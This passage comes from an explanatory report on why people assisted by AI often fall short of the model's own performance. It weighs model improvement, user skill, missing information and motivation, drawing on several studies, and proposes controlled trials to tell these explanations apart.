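The simplest remedy is to keep improving the models. When newer models answered old ChatGPT prompts, the estimated failure rate fell by more than three-quarters without any user training. In METR's pilot study, a stronger model nearly halved the time people needed to reach the same result. Agents can also detect some of the gaps in a request by exploring the user's data.

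Jahani and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why skill might matter less over time. In their model, a user keeps refining a prompt until further effort isn't worth it. The quality of the result is then

quality = 1 − k / (θ × s)

where θ is the ability of the AI, s is the skill of the user and k is the cost of effort. Suppose k is 0.1. With an AI whose ability is 0.5, a user with a skill of 0.5 reaches a quality of 0.6, and one with a skill of 1 reaches 0.8. If the AI's ability doubles to 1, they reach 0.8 and 0.9. Both do better, and the difference between them halves.

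Merali tested how better models affect professionals' work. Each participant worked without AI or with one of 13 models, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. On the analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52.

| | Model alone | Assisted user |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5.0 to 6.0 | about 4.3 |

Users assisted by a weak model did better than either users or the model alone, which is called synergy. Users assisted by a strong model also outperformed users working alone, but did much worse than the model alone. A tenfold increase in training compute raised the model's own grade by 0.51 points but had no detectable effect on assisted users' grades.

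Each year of progress in the models cut the time users took to do a task by about 8 percent. People seem to have used better models to save time rather than to do better work.

Merali concludes that people improve weak drafts and make strong ones worse. That may be right, but the grades don't show why quality fell. Users may have given the model only part of the task, so that it never produced a strong draft. Or they may have stopped when the work seemed good enough. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 for a grade of at least 5, so they had reason to aim higher than 4.3, but also to finish quickly.

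The flat grades are the best evidence against waiting for better models, but they come from a narrow setting. The tasks took less than an hour, the 2025 models are no longer the best, and everyone used a plain chat window. A stronger model might help more if it could open the files itself or ask for information the user had left out.

### What a better model can't supply

No model can act on a fact it has no way of finding out. The sports club's treasurer recorded cash payments in a paper notebook, so an agent with access to every file on the computer would still have sent reminders to people who had paid in cash.

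In the test with freelance software jobs, missing information accounted for 69 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 94 failures when it had no contact with the client. A model that was better only at programming could have fixed at most the other 25, though one that was better at guessing the missing information might have fixed more.

A capable model can reduce how much people need to tell it. Wang and colleagues, who study programming agents, want agents to remember users' preferences and learn from earlier work. But they argue that designing for human involvement is "not a temporary workaround for immature models", because people and agents often work out the goal together. Someone who discovers what they want by reading a draft couldn't have described it at the start, even to a perfect model.

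Borretti (2026) argues in *Human Bottlenecks* that many people have no serious use for the AI help they imagine. Those who want an AI to write flashcards usually don't study with flashcards, and an AI that organizes notes does little for someone with no project that needs the notes. He also thinks most people's results depend on motivation, intelligence and knowledge, which software can't change much.

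He also argues that people who know too little about a subject may never think to ask a question, because they don't understand why it matters or how to judge the answer. He concludes that education has become more valuable, because educated people can get more out of AI.

The Tennessee students who ignored their tutor fit this account, and so do the stronger students in Sierra Leone, who gained more than the weaker ones. Other evidence fits less well. The professionals in Merali's study produced better work with AI, although their intelligence and education had not changed. In the valuation study, using the AI's material was associated with a larger improvement among less experienced people. Borretti accepts that outside help can make some difference but doubts that it will transform anyone's life.

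His argument also can't explain every shortfall. The participants in the Oxford health trial had a clear question and a written description of the illness, yet they missed answers that the models could give. A lack of purpose may explain why someone never opens the chatbot, but not why someone who receives the right diagnosis leaves it out of their final answer.

### How to tell the explanations apart

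Researchers could compare the explanations by giving people the same tasks and changing one thing at a time. They would mark each person's final answer and run each model alone on the full task.

| Suspected cause | Change to test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Users lack skill | Lessons, with the same chatbot | Trained people do no better than others who have had as much practice |
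| The chat window | A different interface, with the same model and files | People's results are equally good in both |
| Training for single answers | The same model with added training for conversations | It asks better questions, but people's final answers don't improve |
| The model isn't good enough yet | A stronger model in the same window | The model's own score rises and the assisted user's doesn't |

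Merali's grades match the result in the bottom row, at least for short tasks in a chat window. None of the other changes has been tested as directly. A trial of lessons needs a comparison group that spends the same time on something else. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026), 28 people had a 45-minute lesson on prompting and 27 had one on understanding code, but a trial of that size can reliably detect only a large difference.

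The effects of these changes are hard to separate. A new release usually knows more than an old one and may also be better at conversation, so if people get better results with it, either improvement could be the reason. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by training two versions of the same model. An agent differs from a chatbot in both its interface and the files it can read, so a fair test of the interface would have to give chatbot users the same files.

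More than one explanation may be right. Better questions from the model might help only people who know enough to answer them, and lessons might help more in a chat window than with a tool that already asks for the necessary facts. To detect such interactions, a trial would have to test the changes in combination. With two versions each of the lessons, the interface and the model, testing every combination would take eight groups.

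Testing Borretti's account would require a different kind of study, because researchers who assign a task also give participants a reason to do it. They would have to follow people working on projects they chose themselves for several months, and compare those who have a customer, an exam or a deadline with those who only like the idea of the project.
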